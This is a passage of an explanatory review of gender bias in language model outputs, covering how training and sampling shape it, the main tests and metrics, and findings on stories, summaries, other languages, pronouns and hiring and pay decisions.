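# Gender bias in language model outputs: where it comes from and the ethics of correcting it

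## What does it mean for a language model's output to be gender-biased?

Gender bias in a language model is a systematic difference in how its text treats women and men. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text; chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large ones. If a user asks for a story about an engineer, the model will usually give the engineer a name and a pronoun, and so a gender the user never mentioned. If a user asks it to assess a job application, the gender suggested by the applicant's name may change the assessment. Researchers were studying such patterns before these chatbots existed. In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues reported that word embeddings, lists of numbers that older software used to represent words, linked "man" with "computer programmer" and "woman" with "homemaker".

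People use "bias" for quite different findings, and two researchers can disagree about whether the same output contains too many women or too few. Much of the confusion goes away once researchers state what the model did, what they compared it with, and in which direction it differed.

### How a model is trained, and why its answers vary

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. The developer gathers a huge body of text, called a training corpus, and has the model predict each token (a word or a fragment of one) from the tokens before it. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to give the token that came next a higher probability. If sentences about plumbers in the corpus continue with "he" more often than with "she", training pushes the model to give "he" the higher probability because this makes its errors smaller, even though nobody wrote a rule about plumbers.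 Pretraining produces a base model, which continues a text but does not reliably follow instructions.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting which texts a model has trained on, defines three common methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on prompts paired with example responses, still by predicting the next token. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it trains on pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected, to make answers like the chosen one more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a fixed rule checks the model's answers, for instance to mathematics problems, and training reinforces those that pass. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), replaces the rule with a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

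*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) released the data and intermediate versions of a model from each of these stages, which makes it unusually useful for tracing where a bias comes from. Pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Two much shorter stages followed, one on text selected for mathematics, code and general knowledge and one on long documents, and then SFT, DPO and RLVR. For the larger of the two model sizes, training the base model took about 47 days and post-training about nine. The developers deliberately included some instruction data in the middle stage of base training, so the base model had already trained on assistant-style text and is not a pure stand-in for the raw internet.

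A trained model can answer the same prompt in different ways. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a paper on AI-written code, describes how the same prompt can yield programs that differ only in one variable's name or that use different algorithms. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that low temperatures amplify likely tokens and suppress unlikely ones. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token.

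Temperature can in principle have a large effect on gender. Suppose a model is choosing a pronoun for a florist in a story, and gives "she" a probability of 80% and "he" 20%. At temperature 1, about one florist in five is a man. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become 94% and 6%, because the calculation squares both and rescales them to add up to one. At temperature 0, every florist is a woman, because the model always picks the more likely pronoun.

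The evidence is mixed on how much sampling settings affect gender in a model's output. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) sampled stories from Olmo 3 at four temperatures and found that each one-standard-deviation increase in temperature multiplied the odds of a female character by 0.71. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compared an earlier Olmo model's output with its training corpus and found that sampling settings and prompt type together explained less than 3% of the variation in gender. Either way, one answer reveals very little about a model, so a study has to sample many and report its settings.

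### Assigning, describing and deciding

The term "gender bias" covers three behaviours. A model *assigns* a gender when the prompt states none, as with the florist. It *describes* people whose gender the prompt states, and may praise one person's warmth and another's expertise. It also *makes or advises on decisions* about people, such as whom to interview or what salary to suggest. Gadhia and colleagues call the first setting "gender-assumed" and the second "gender-given", and they tested both because the result in one does not determine the result in the other. For example, a model might write about as many female surgeons as male ones but dwell on the women's kindness. It might also describe both identically but recommend a lower salary for the women.

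These kinds of bias also matter for different reasons. Assignment and description mostly raise the risk of representational harm, and decisions the risk of allocative harm. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) defines representational harm as representing or referring to someone in a negative, stereotypical, denigrating or unfair way because of their identity. It defines allocative harm, which it calls "allocational", as an inequitable distribution of resources, opportunities or services, such as loans or jobs. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Stańczak and Augenstein, 2021) follows a framework by Crawford and divides representational harm into types that include stereotyping, denigration and under-representation, where a group appears disproportionately rarely.

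The link between representational and allocational harm is disputable. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls allocational bias a direct consequence of representational bias. Rauh and colleagues make the weaker claim that representational harm is often upstream of allocational harm, and add that it can do damage on its own. The weaker claim seems safer, because a model could favour men's loan applications without showing gender bias in the stories it writes, or write stories full of female nurses without causing anyone to be denied a loan.

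An unequal number is not in itself a harm of either kind. A model that writes only male characters when a user asks for stories about medieval popes harms nobody. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2020 review by Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues, which found that papers on "bias" rested on a wide range of moral concerns, often stated only briefly or vaguely.

### The main kinds of test

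*Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) sorts bias measures by what they examine: a model's internal representations of words, the probabilities it gives to tokens, or the text it generates. Work on chatbots relies mainly on probabilities and generated text, and repeatedly uses four kinds of test.

In a **sentence completion** test, the tester supplies an opening such as "The electrician said that" and looks up the probabilities of the next word. Suppose "he" gets 60%, "she" 15% and other words the rest. Excluding the other words gives 80% male and 20% female. As Lum and colleagues point out, the tester could also generate many completions and count them, and with enough completions the counts would give the same figures. Counting works even when the tester cannot see the probabilities.

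One test for gender bias uses ambiguous pronouns, as in "The plumber phoned the librarian because she was running late." The sentence doesn't settle who was late, so a model that picks the librarian for "she" and the plumber for "he" is relying on the stereotype. Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, found that the models of that time were three to six times more likely to choose the occupation that matched the stereotype. The models did not mention the ambiguity in 95% of items, but they recognised it when the prompt asked about it directly. In a related test, WinoBias, the sentence has a right answer: "The plumber apologised to the librarian because she had flooded the kitchen." If a model names the plumber with 90% probability when the pronoun is "he" and 60% when it is "she", its score is the 30-point gap. Kotek and her co-authors wrote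 new sentences because WinoBias is so widely used that its sentences have probably entered training corpora.

**Open-ended stories.** The tester asks for a story about, say, a beekeeper in 100 separate conversations and counts how many of the beekeepers are women. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, used this format to study 106 occupations, partly because the prompt does not reveal the purpose of the test. It also resembles what people ask of chatbots. The main difficulty is identifying the character's gender. Chen and colleagues used first names, since a story may have several characters or a first-person narrator, and their name classifier agreed with hand labels in 98.77% of 3,000 stories. Gadhia and colleagues had a second language model read each story. When the prompt had stated the character's gender, the second model identified it correctly 90.5%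 of the time, so its errors could obscure small differences. Thaler and colleagues counted gendered words and discarded any text that contained both male and female words or neither.

**Swap tests.** A swap test compares a model's responses to two texts that differ only in the person's gender, such as a request for career advice from "Emma" and the same request from "Jack". It needs no outside statistics because the two versions are compared with each other. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large benchmark, automated the swaps by exchanging gendered words ("grandfather" for "grandmother") and first names. *Exposing the Unsaid* (2026) combined swapping with sentence completion by having the base model Apertus-8B continue "After receiving their degree, [name] wants to become a" for women's and men's names. Women's names led mostly to caring, assisting and teaching jobs, with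 "nurse" and "teacher" prominent. "Lawyer" was split almost evenly between women's and men's names, 48.7% to 51.3%, while "professional" went to men's names by 68.6% to 31.4%. However, swapping names can change more than gender, because names also suggest age and ethnicity, and their associations change over the decades.

The results of these tests do not reliably agree. Lum and colleagues ran short artificial tests and three longer, realistic tasks (bedtime stories, user profiles and English exercises) on Llama 2 and PaLM models, which are now several generations old. Among the three Llama 2 sizes, the middle one looked least biased on every artificial test. By two of the three measures, it was least biased in only one realistic task, and by the third measure it was least biased in none. Results from the realistic tasks did not agree much with one another either. A result from one kind of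 test is therefore weak evidence about how the same model will behave in a different use.

### Too many women or too few?

Outside swap tests, a count of women means little until someone chooses a distribution to compare it with. Suppose a job's workforce is 20% female, but the public believes it is 10% female. Of 100 stories a model writes about the job, 35 have a woman as the main character.

| Yardstick | Women by the yardstick | Women in the stories | Difference |
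|---|---|---|---|
| Workforce | 20% | 35% | 15 points too many |
| Equal split | 50% | 35% | 15 points too few |
| Public belief | 10% | 35% | 25 points too many |

With 100 stories, the margin of error is about nine points either way, and all three yardsticks fall outside it. Chance therefore doesn't explain the disagreement, which comes entirely from the choice of comparison. That choice also determines whether a change counts as an "overcorrection", meaning that it moves the output past a yardstick. If an earlier version of the model wrote 5 women in 100, the new version has overcorrected relative to the workforce and to belief, but is still short of an equal split.

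The same model can score very differently depending on the standard used to measure bias. In *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data*, Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal (2023) scored older fill-in-the-blank models against an equal split, which they call normative, and against national employment data, which they call descriptive. One model, RoBERTa, matched the equal split to within five points in 0.15% of cases and the US employment pattern in 42.81%. All of the matches with the employment pattern came from occupations in which women are the majority. One would expect this result from a model that leaned female for nearly every job and so was right when most of the workers were women.

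Each yardstick has weaknesses. Workforce figures depend on the country and combine some jobs. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, for instance, has one category for writers and authors. Chen and colleagues took their figures for belief from a 2003 study in which people rated occupations from 1 (female) to 7 (male). They converted each rating to a male percentage by subtracting one and dividing by six, so that 6.4 becomes 90%. But a rating of how male a job seems is not quite an estimate of the share of men who do it, and opinions may have changed since 2003. An equal split has no measurement problem, but it describes no actual labour market. Researchers can also use a yardstick without adopting it as a goal. Gadhia and colleagues state that they treat workforce data as a reference point and not as a target for models.

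### The measures

Three formulas cover most of the findings on assigned gender. Let pᵢ be the share of women in the model's output for occupation i, qᵢ the share under the yardstick, and N the number of occupations.

*Average deviation* = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)

This measure is the model's share of women minus the yardstick's share, averaged across occupations. A positive result means the model's output has a higher share of women than the yardstick, on average. Chen and colleagues use the same formula with shares of men, so a negative number in their results means more women. The measure shows the direction of the average error, but opposite errors cancel. For example, if the model's share of women is thirty points too high among mechanics and thirty points too low among nurses, the average is zero.

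*Total variation distance* = ½ × (|p − q| + |(1 − p) − (1 − q)|) = |p − q|

This is half the sum of the gaps for women and for men. With only two genders the gaps are equal, so the distance is the size of the difference without its sign. Studies then average it over occupations, and errors in opposite directions no longer cancel. When the reference is an equal split, as in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, the distance becomes |p − 0.5|, which runs from 0 to 0.5. It doesn't show the direction of the bias, so 35% women and 65% women both score 0.15. In Thaler and colleagues' study, the base model and the fully post-trained version scored nearly the same for legal occupations, 0.28 and 0.26, yet across most occupations the base model under-represented women and the post-trained one over-represented them.

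*Kendall's rank correlation*, τ = (agreeing pairs − reversed pairs) / (all pairs)

Kendall's τ measures how closely the model's ranking of occupations from most male to most female matches the yardstick's. It is based on whether the two rankings put each pair of occupations in the same order. τ is 1 if all pairs agree and −1 if all are reversed. A value near 0 means there is little or no relation between the rankings.

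### Level and ordering

Average deviation concerns the overall share of women in the output, while Kendall's τ concerns how occupations rank from most male to most female, regardless of that share. A second invented example shows that either can change without the other. Model B, included for contrast, produces 60% women for every occupation.

| Share of women | Workforce | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
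| Carpenter | 3% | 5% | 60% |
| Doctor | 45% | 75% | 60% |
| Nurse | 87% | 99% | 60% |
| Mean | 45% | 59.7% | 60% |

The two models are similar in level, with Model A averaging 14.7 points above the workforce and Model B 15 points. But Model A's ranking agrees with the workforce's on all three pairs, so its τ is 1, while Model B has no ranking, so its τ is 0 by the formula above. Someone who read only the averages would conclude that the models behave alike, while τ alone would not show that three quarters of Model A's doctors are women.

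Total variation distance distinguishes between the models, but which one scores better depends on the reference distribution. Model A is closer to the workforce (14.7 points, compared with 33 for Model B), while Model B is far closer to an equal split (10 points, compared with 39.7 for Model A).

A high τ should be read alongside the shares of women in each occupation, because τ reflects only their ranking and ignores the size of the gaps. A model that made 49% of its carpenters, 50% of its doctors and 51% of its nurses women would also score a perfect 1, but few people would call it stereotyped.

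### Why most studies count two genders

Every formula above assumes that the shares of women and men add up to 100%. Most studies make the same assumption for practical reasons, though their authors generally acknowledge that gender is not binary. The employment data that Touileb and colleagues and Gadhia and colleagues use record only women and men, which leaves no figure for non-binary carpenters to compare with a model's output. Thaler and colleagues add that counting words requires terms that clearly mark a gender, and "they" may refer to one person or to several.

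The choice affects the numbers as well as the coverage. If 100 stories contain 35 women, 55 men and 10 characters of no stated gender, women appear in 35% of all stories but 39% of those that a binary count keeps. If a model learned to avoid gendering its characters, a binary count would exclude more and more of its output, and its score would depend only on the remaining stories. These studies do not measure how models portray non-binary people.

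## How do language models portray women and men in what they write?

The best-known early results on chatbots, from 2023, showed familiar stereotypes. Newer models write about many more women, often in jobs that people think of as male, but still rank jobs from male to female much as people do. The direction of the skew also depends on the task. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, writes mostly female characters in stories about someone at work, but hardly any in stories about a talking animal.

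### The results of 2023

In the ambiguous-pronoun test by Kotek, Dockum and Sun, four models were on average 6.8 times more likely to pick a stereotypically female job when the pronoun was "she", and 3.4 times more likely to pick a stereotypically male one when it was "he". When the sentence made the answer clear by naming "Mary, the doctor" and "John, the nurse", every model got at least 97% of the answers right, so the stereotype mattered mainly when the sentence was ambiguous. The models' explanations were unreliable. In sentences that differed only in the pronoun, one model matched "he" with the professor and "she" with the teaching assistant, and its explanation for both answers was that the pronoun refers to the closest noun.

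In *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) compared the reference letters that language models write for women and men. They made a female and a male version of each Wikipedia biography they used, and collected 6,028 letters from ChatGPT and 4,228 from Alpaca, a smaller model. A classifier labelled sentences as agentic (about leading, achieving or speaking up) or communal (about warmth, helping or getting on with others). Both models wrote a larger share of agentic sentences for men. Given the same biography, ChatGPT called the woman "great to work with" and the man "a standout in the industry". Invented details added to the gap, because the sentences in women's letters that the biography did not support were less agentic than the letters as a whole.

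The difference is statistically very clear but not large. The published test statistics imply a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation for both models, assuming each model's letters were split evenly between women and men. The lists of typical words also divide less neatly by gender than the paper's title suggests. ChatGPT's most female-leaning adjectives included "warm" and "emotional", but its most male-leaning ones included "kind", "humble" and "charming".

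A systematic review, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, reports that Kaplan and colleagues found more agentic terms for men than for women in letters written by GPT-3.5. *Gender biases in GPT-4 generated biographies* examined 420 biographies of eminent Italian and French people. Human writers tend to call a man by his surname ("Fermi") and a woman by her full name or first name ("Samantha"). GPT-4's biographies reproduced such habits and sometimes exaggerated them.

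### Stories about people at work

By 2025, the overall share of women in models' stories had risen well above their share of the workforce. Chen and colleagues had ten models from Google, Meta and OpenAI each write 75 stories for each of 106 occupations, using a prompt that asked for the main character's full name. Women typically made up between 65% and just over 80% of a model's characters. They made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did in only five. The models often made most of the characters women even in jobs that people rate as neutral or slightly male, such as lawyer.

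The stereotype ordering survived. For all ten models, the ranking of occupations was closer to people's ratings of how male or female each job seems than to US employment data. Four of the ten illustrate the range:

| Model | τ with employment data | τ with people's ratings | Women, compared with employment data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.66 | 0.74 | 14 points more |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.57 | 19 points more |
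| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.34 | 0.46 | 18 points more |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 0.56 | 0.64 | 29 points more |

Gemma 2 2B had both the smallest excess of women and the most stereotyped ranking of the ten.

Models' ordering of occupations seems strongly stereotyped, but it is less certain that it follows stereotypes much more closely than it follows the labour market. For GPT-4o the two correlations are nearly equal. Leaving ties aside, its ranking agrees with the employment data on about 77% of pairs of occupations and with the stereotype ratings on about 78%. Chen and colleagues tested whether each correlation differs from zero, but did not report testing whether they differ from each other. The employment data also lump some jobs together, which may weaken their correlation with any detailed ranking. Kotek, Dockum and Sun also found higher correlations with the ratings than with the employment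 data in their pronoun test (τ of 0.67 against 0.50 for "he", and 0.49 against 0.46 for "she"), but both teams used the same ratings from 2003, so the second result is not fully independent support.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues ran the test on GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model without modern post-training. Men were the main characters in 82% of its stories. GPT-2 XL also differs from GPT-4o in size and training text, so this comparison alone cannot explain why the percentage changed.

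Inferring gender from names has limits, even though the classifier nearly always agreed with human labels. The method cannot identify non-binary characters, so it counts an "Elena" as a woman even when the story calls the character "they". The researchers dropped only names that the classifier scored as almost exactly balanced, so a name that leans slightly one way counted fully for that gender. If a model keeps reusing the same few names, one misclassified name affects many stories. Asking for a full name also pushes the model to choose a gender, because most first names signal one. Without that request, the model might have written about "the lawyer" without specifying a gender.

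A pronoun test suggests that names alone do not explain the result. In *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025) had 22 models continue sentences such as "My friend is a doctor", using 40 heavily male and 40 heavily female occupations. Claude 4 Sonnet used "she" for 72% of the friends, "he" for 26% and "they" for 2%. Llama 4 also favoured "she". The two Gemini 1.5 models used "he" and "she" about equally, although both heavily overrepresented women relative to the workforce in the stories that Chen and colleagues collected. The size of the skew evidently depends on the prompt as well as the model.

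### Stories about talking animals

In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) found nearly the opposite when the characters were animals. They gave six models the start of a story in which an animal says it must go somewhere, and asked for up to three sentences about what happened when it arrived. They varied the animal (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit), the destination (farm, kitchen, river or store) and the temperature, and generated 23,800 completions. They used software to identify which pronouns referred to the animal. The models used "he" in 40.6% of completions and "she" in 2.2%. In the other 57.2%, they called the animal "it" or repeated its name.

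| | Neutral or no pronoun | "He" | "She" | "She" as a share of "he" and "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

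More than half of the few female characters were cats. Dogs were female in 19 of 3,400 stories and bears in eight. Changing the models' temperature setting made little difference. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote male animals much more often than the older GPT-4o did, so the skew has not shrunk with every release.

The figures for people come from an earlier survey in which 1,327 readers of *The Pudding*, a data journalism site, completed almost the same story. These readers are not a random sample of the public, and their version always sent the animal to the river. The fairest comparison therefore uses only the models' river stories, where "he" appeared in 31.6% and "she" in 2.8%. In those stories, the models made the animal male about a fifth less often than people did, and female about four fifths less often.

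Finkley and colleagues argue from this that neutral wording can make a masculine skew worse, because it displaces female characters while male ones remain. In the university's account of the study (University of Washington, 2026), Walsh hypothesizes that AI companies use neutrality to avoid gender bias in ambiguous contexts, but adds that outsiders can only "poke at" these largely proprietary models. The comparison with people fits the argument better than the differences between models do. Olmo 3 was the most neutral model, and its ratio of "she" to "he" came closest to the human one. GPT-5.1 was the least neutral and had one of the lowest ratios. Six models are too few to settle the matter, but how often a model avoids gender seems largely unrelated to which gender it uses when it doesn't.

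### How both results can be true

GPT-4o was tested in both studies, so the choice of models alone doesn't explain the contrast. In its stories about jobs, the share of women was 19 percentage points higher than in the workforce, but it wrote 14 times as many male animals as female ones.

The prompts explain part of this. Giving a character a full name nearly requires the model to choose a gender, while a bear can be "it" for a whole story. That explains why so many of the animals in the stories were neutral, but not why 93% of GPT-4o's gendered animals were male, so something about the subject must matter too.

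Human writing has a similar split. Finkley and colleagues cite McCabe and colleagues, who found that female human characters became steadily more common in children's books over the twentieth century, while female animal characters did not. Finkley and colleagues also suspect that developers have adjusted their models' behaviour for stories about doctors or flight attendants, which have drawn a lot of criticism, but have never considered stories about bears. If so, later training increased the number of women in stories about such jobs, but models still default to "he" elsewhere.

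A third task gives this explanation some support. In *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite short texts about people. Where the original used a neutral noun such as "healthcare worker" and no gendered pronoun, the models added "he" more often than "she", even though the characters were human and some were described by occupation. But nobody has run the most direct test, which would give one model two versions of the same story opening, one about a bear and one about a baker. Until someone does, the claim that recent models over-represent women should be limited to English stories and sentences about people in named occupations, where the evidence is strongest.

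### Descriptions when the text states a person's gender

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) is the most realistic test so far of how models describe people whose gender the text states, because it used real records. Rickman took 617 notes that social workers at a London local authority had written about older people, excluding notes where changing the person's gender would make no sense, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. He made a second version of each note with the gender changed. Four models then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

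The results differed sharply by model. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any measure. BART and T5, two models from 2019, showed some, and the 7-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma showed the most. Gemma's summaries used words about physical health about 5% more often for men (15,065 times against 14,391) and words about mental health about 8% more often. Single words differed more. "Complex" appeared 167 times for men and 105 times for women, "unable" 373 times for men and 276 for women, and "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women.

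For example, Gemma wrote from the same note that a man was in hospital with "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" and that a woman had "subsequent health complications". Another pair of summaries described an 84-year-old man as having a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility, and his female counterpart as independent "despite her limitations". To check whether the model was inventing illnesses for men, Rickman searched for 54 medical terms in the summaries and the original notes. He found only 18 invented diagnoses across all four models, so the gap came mainly from the models leaving things out of the women's summaries.

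In one study, Gemma's social care summaries scored as more positive for women than for men on automatic sentiment measures. A positive tone would be an advantage in a reference letter, but social care services go to those with the greatest need, so a more positive summary may make a woman less likely to get help. Researchers need to know what a document is for before they can tell which gender a difference in tone favours. The study did not test whether social workers would make different decisions after reading the summaries.

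There are other reasons not to generalise. In his university's statement, *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (LSE, 2025), Rickman stressed that the problems he found concerned one model. Google responded that Gemma was already in its third generation, according to Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women’s health care*. Llama 3 had a clean result, but it had also tidied the notes and written the gender-swapped versions, which may have made them easier for it to summarise evenly. Rickman also cites work by Zhang and colleagues that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia content.

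### Languages with grammatical gender

English mostly marks a person's gender through pronouns. In Italian, job titles and adjectives usually mark it too, so a lawyer is an *avvocato* or an *avvocata*, and it is hard to leave the gender open. In *Job Unfair*, Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues (2025) compared the two languages by having nine freely available models complete sentences about people in hundreds of occupations, such as "they are a kitchen helper and they are". Each sentence had masculine, feminine and neutral versions. The neutral Italian versions used an asterisk, as in *avvocat\**. Two annotators labelled 4,500 of the completions by hand.

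The models changed the person's gender in 0.33% of the English completions and 36.6% of the Italian ones. They never did so when the prompt was masculine, and most of the changes were towards the masculine. The sample had equal numbers of masculine, feminine and neutral prompts, so in Italian the models got the gender wrong for more than half of the feminine and neutral prompts. Some of this reflects the language as much as the models. Italian writers also use the masculine for people in general, and many texts do not use the gender-neutral asterisk, a recent convention. The annotators were also strict, and in English they counted a woman who "aspires to be a foreman" as a change of gender.

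In 12.3% of Italian prompts with feminine job titles, compared with 1.9% of those with masculine ones, the models also mistook the title for something abstract, such as a business, rather than a person. They sometimes mistook feminine titles for objects too. This confusion is easy to make in Italian because some feminine endings also form the names of machines, such as *lavatrice* (washing machine).

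In English, 4% of completions about women mentioned physical appearance, compared with 1% of those about men, and almost all the models used communal language more often for women. Post-trained models generally described women in more agentic terms than base models did in English, but in less agentic terms in Italian. Casula and colleagues suggest that developers concentrate post-training on English, so its effects on other languages are partly accidental. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

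Results from other languages agree that English findings do not carry over automatically:

- **French, German and Russian.** *Cross-Lingual Gender Bias in LLMs through Workplace Scenario Simulations* (2025) analysed 4,050 workplace dialogues by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o4-mini, and found that masculine forms made up about 60%. GPT-4o's English stories about people at work lean the other way, although a masculine form in these languages need not refer to a man.
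- **Persian.** *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) asked models to name people in various professions. Engineers, plumbers and carpenters almost never received women's names, and the gap between "male" and "female" jobs was wider in Persian than in English.
- **Czech and Slovenian.** Derner and Batistič, in *Gender Representation Bias Analysis in LLM-Generated Czech and Slovenian Texts*, found that some models referred to women and men about equally often, while the balance varied substantially from model to model.

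The broadest comparison, *Gender Representation in Large Language Models* (Urman, Domahidi and colleagues, 2026), covers 24 open models in English, German, Russian, Czech, Albanian and Serbian. It tested which gender the models associate with traits such as dominance, weakness and giftedness, with "non-binary" as a possible answer. Traditional stereotypes persisted to varying degrees, and the associations with non-binary people differed considerably between languages. Changing the temperature did not remove the patterns, which suggests that they come from the trained model rather than from how words are sampled.

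### Non-binary people and pronouns

When nothing in a prompt calls for another pronoun, models write almost entirely about women and men. In the "My friend is a doctor" test, "they" rarely made up more than 10% of any model's pronouns. It was more common after sentences about hobbies and personality, where it reached 27% to 32% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 4 and DeepSeek V3. None of the 22 models produced a neopronoun, a newer pronoun such as "xe" or "ze" that some non-binary people use. In the animal stories, models used "they" for a single animal only twice in 23,800 completions, while about 3% of the human respondents did so, according to the University of Washington.

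What counts as a fair result here is debatable. Shan and colleagues leave "they" out of this calculation and give a perfect score to a model that uses every other pronoun group equally often. That makes "xe" as common as "she", which few people would want by default. A model that used only "he" and "she", in equal shares, would score about 0.6 out of 1. A low score on this part of the index is therefore weak evidence of a harm.

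It is more reasonable to expect a model to keep using a pronoun that is already in the text. Shan and colleagues gave models passages that each used one of eleven sets of pronouns and checked whether the continuation used the same set. Claude 4 did so 75% of the time on average and GPT-4o 73%, compared with 22% for GPT-2. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored poorly partly because nearly half of its continuations had no pronoun, and these counted as failures even though they misgendered no one. On math problems, most models were about equally accurate whichever pronoun the problem used.

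Rewriting is a harder test because the model has to carry a person's gender over into new sentences. For *ProText*, 100 native English speakers wrote 640 short texts about people with male, female or neutral names, titles, jobs and family roles. Kotek and colleagues then had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite each text as journalism and, separately, to make it funnier. When the original used "he" or "she", the models got the gender wrong less than 5% of the time. When it used "they" or no pronoun, the models often added a gender, which matched the stereotype if the noun had one, such as "she" for a nurse or "he" for a doctor.

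Some of the errors came from assumptions about couples. In one text, Eli Thompson cooked dinner for "the husband", and GPT-4o changed this to "her husband", making Eli a woman. In other cases the models misread "they" as a plural. For example, one writer referred to a new neighbour, Mr. Jackson, as "they", and a model changed him to "the Jacksons".

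## Do language models judge and advise women and men differently?

In most tests, language models judge and advise women and men differently, often by only a few percentage points, and the direction depends on the task. Recent models tend to favour women when choosing between candidates and to blame women less in personal conflicts, but they tend to suggest higher salaries for men. For example, Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model from 2024, approved women for interviews slightly more often than men in one study, but advised women to ask for less money than men in another.

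### Choosing between two people

Rozado (2026) tested 20 models on 24 kinds of decision in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, published by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank. In twelve scenarios the chosen person benefited, such as by getting a promotion, a mortgage or a university place, and in the other twelve they were harmed, such as by a layoff, an eviction or a deportation. The model chose between two people after reading a document about each, one with a woman's name and "female" in a gender field, the other with a man's name and "male". Each pair of documents appeared twice, with the names and genders swapped the second time. A model that ignored the names and genders would pick the same document both times, and so choose one woman and one man.

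In the favourable scenarios, the models chose the woman in 56.4% of 23,983 decisions. The share of document pairs in which they picked the woman under both labellings was therefore 12.8 percentage points higher than the share in which they picked the man under both. When Rozado removed the gender field and left only the names, the models chose the woman in 54.1% of decisions, so names alone produced almost two thirds of the excess over 50%. The two medical scenarios, triage and organ transplants, showed no significant difference.

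The preference nearly disappeared when being chosen was a disadvantage. The models picked the man in 51.3% of those decisions, and the gap was significant in only one scenario, relationship disputes, where they more often found the man at fault. This counts against the idea that the models favour women in every kind of decision, since they would then also have picked men more often for layoffs and evictions.

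The order of the documents mattered about as much as gender. In the favourable scenarios, the models chose whoever came first 57.2% of the time. This did not cause the gender gap, because women and men came first equally often. Like the gender gap, the order effect shrank in the unfavourable scenarios. Both may have shrunk because those documents differed more clearly in substance, which left less room for irrelevant details to affect the choice, but Rozado did not test this. Language models wrote all the documents, and real applications may differ from one another more than these did.

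### Why a forced choice can reveal a gap that separate scores hide

Rozado cites an earlier study of résumés in which models preferred women when they compared two candidates, but rated women and men almost equally when they scored candidates one at a time. One likely reason is that a model with a very slight preference can still give two equally good candidates the same score, such as 8 out of 10, but when it has to pick one, that preference is enough to decide the choice. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) treats declining to choose between equally good candidates as the right answer, but notes that many real systems do not allow it.

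A forced choice also magnifies small preferences when there are no exact ties. Suppose the gap between two candidates' scores follows a bell curve across pairs, centred on zero with a standard deviation of one point, and being a woman adds *b* points. The model then picks the woman with probability Φ(*b*), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. If *b* is 0.16, this is 56.4%, the figure Rozado found. A sixth of a point on a ten-point scale is easy to miss, especially if the model answers in whole numbers.

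Gender may also be more prominent when a model compares a man and a woman side by side than when it reads a single résumé. Existing results do not distinguish between these explanations. Scoring résumés separately does not guarantee parity either. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, models gave women slightly higher scores even without a direct comparison.

### More likely to be hired, but on lower pay

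Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, told seven models to act as a hiring manager. They took 120 real résumés, five from each of 24 fields, and changed only the applicant's name or the pronouns after it. In separate conversations, they asked each model to rate the candidate's qualifications from 1 to 10, decide whether to hire them given limited places, and propose a total pay offer. The work began as a 2024 thesis, and its models, which include GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are now several generations old.

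Across all the models, women were 14.46% more likely than men to get the job, and most models also rated them as more qualified. Yet five of the seven offered women less money on average. The pay gap was under three cents on the dollar across all industries. The paper also mentions an 11-cent gap, but this comes from an extreme combination of one model (Mistral), one field (consulting), stated pronouns and a prompt about diversity.

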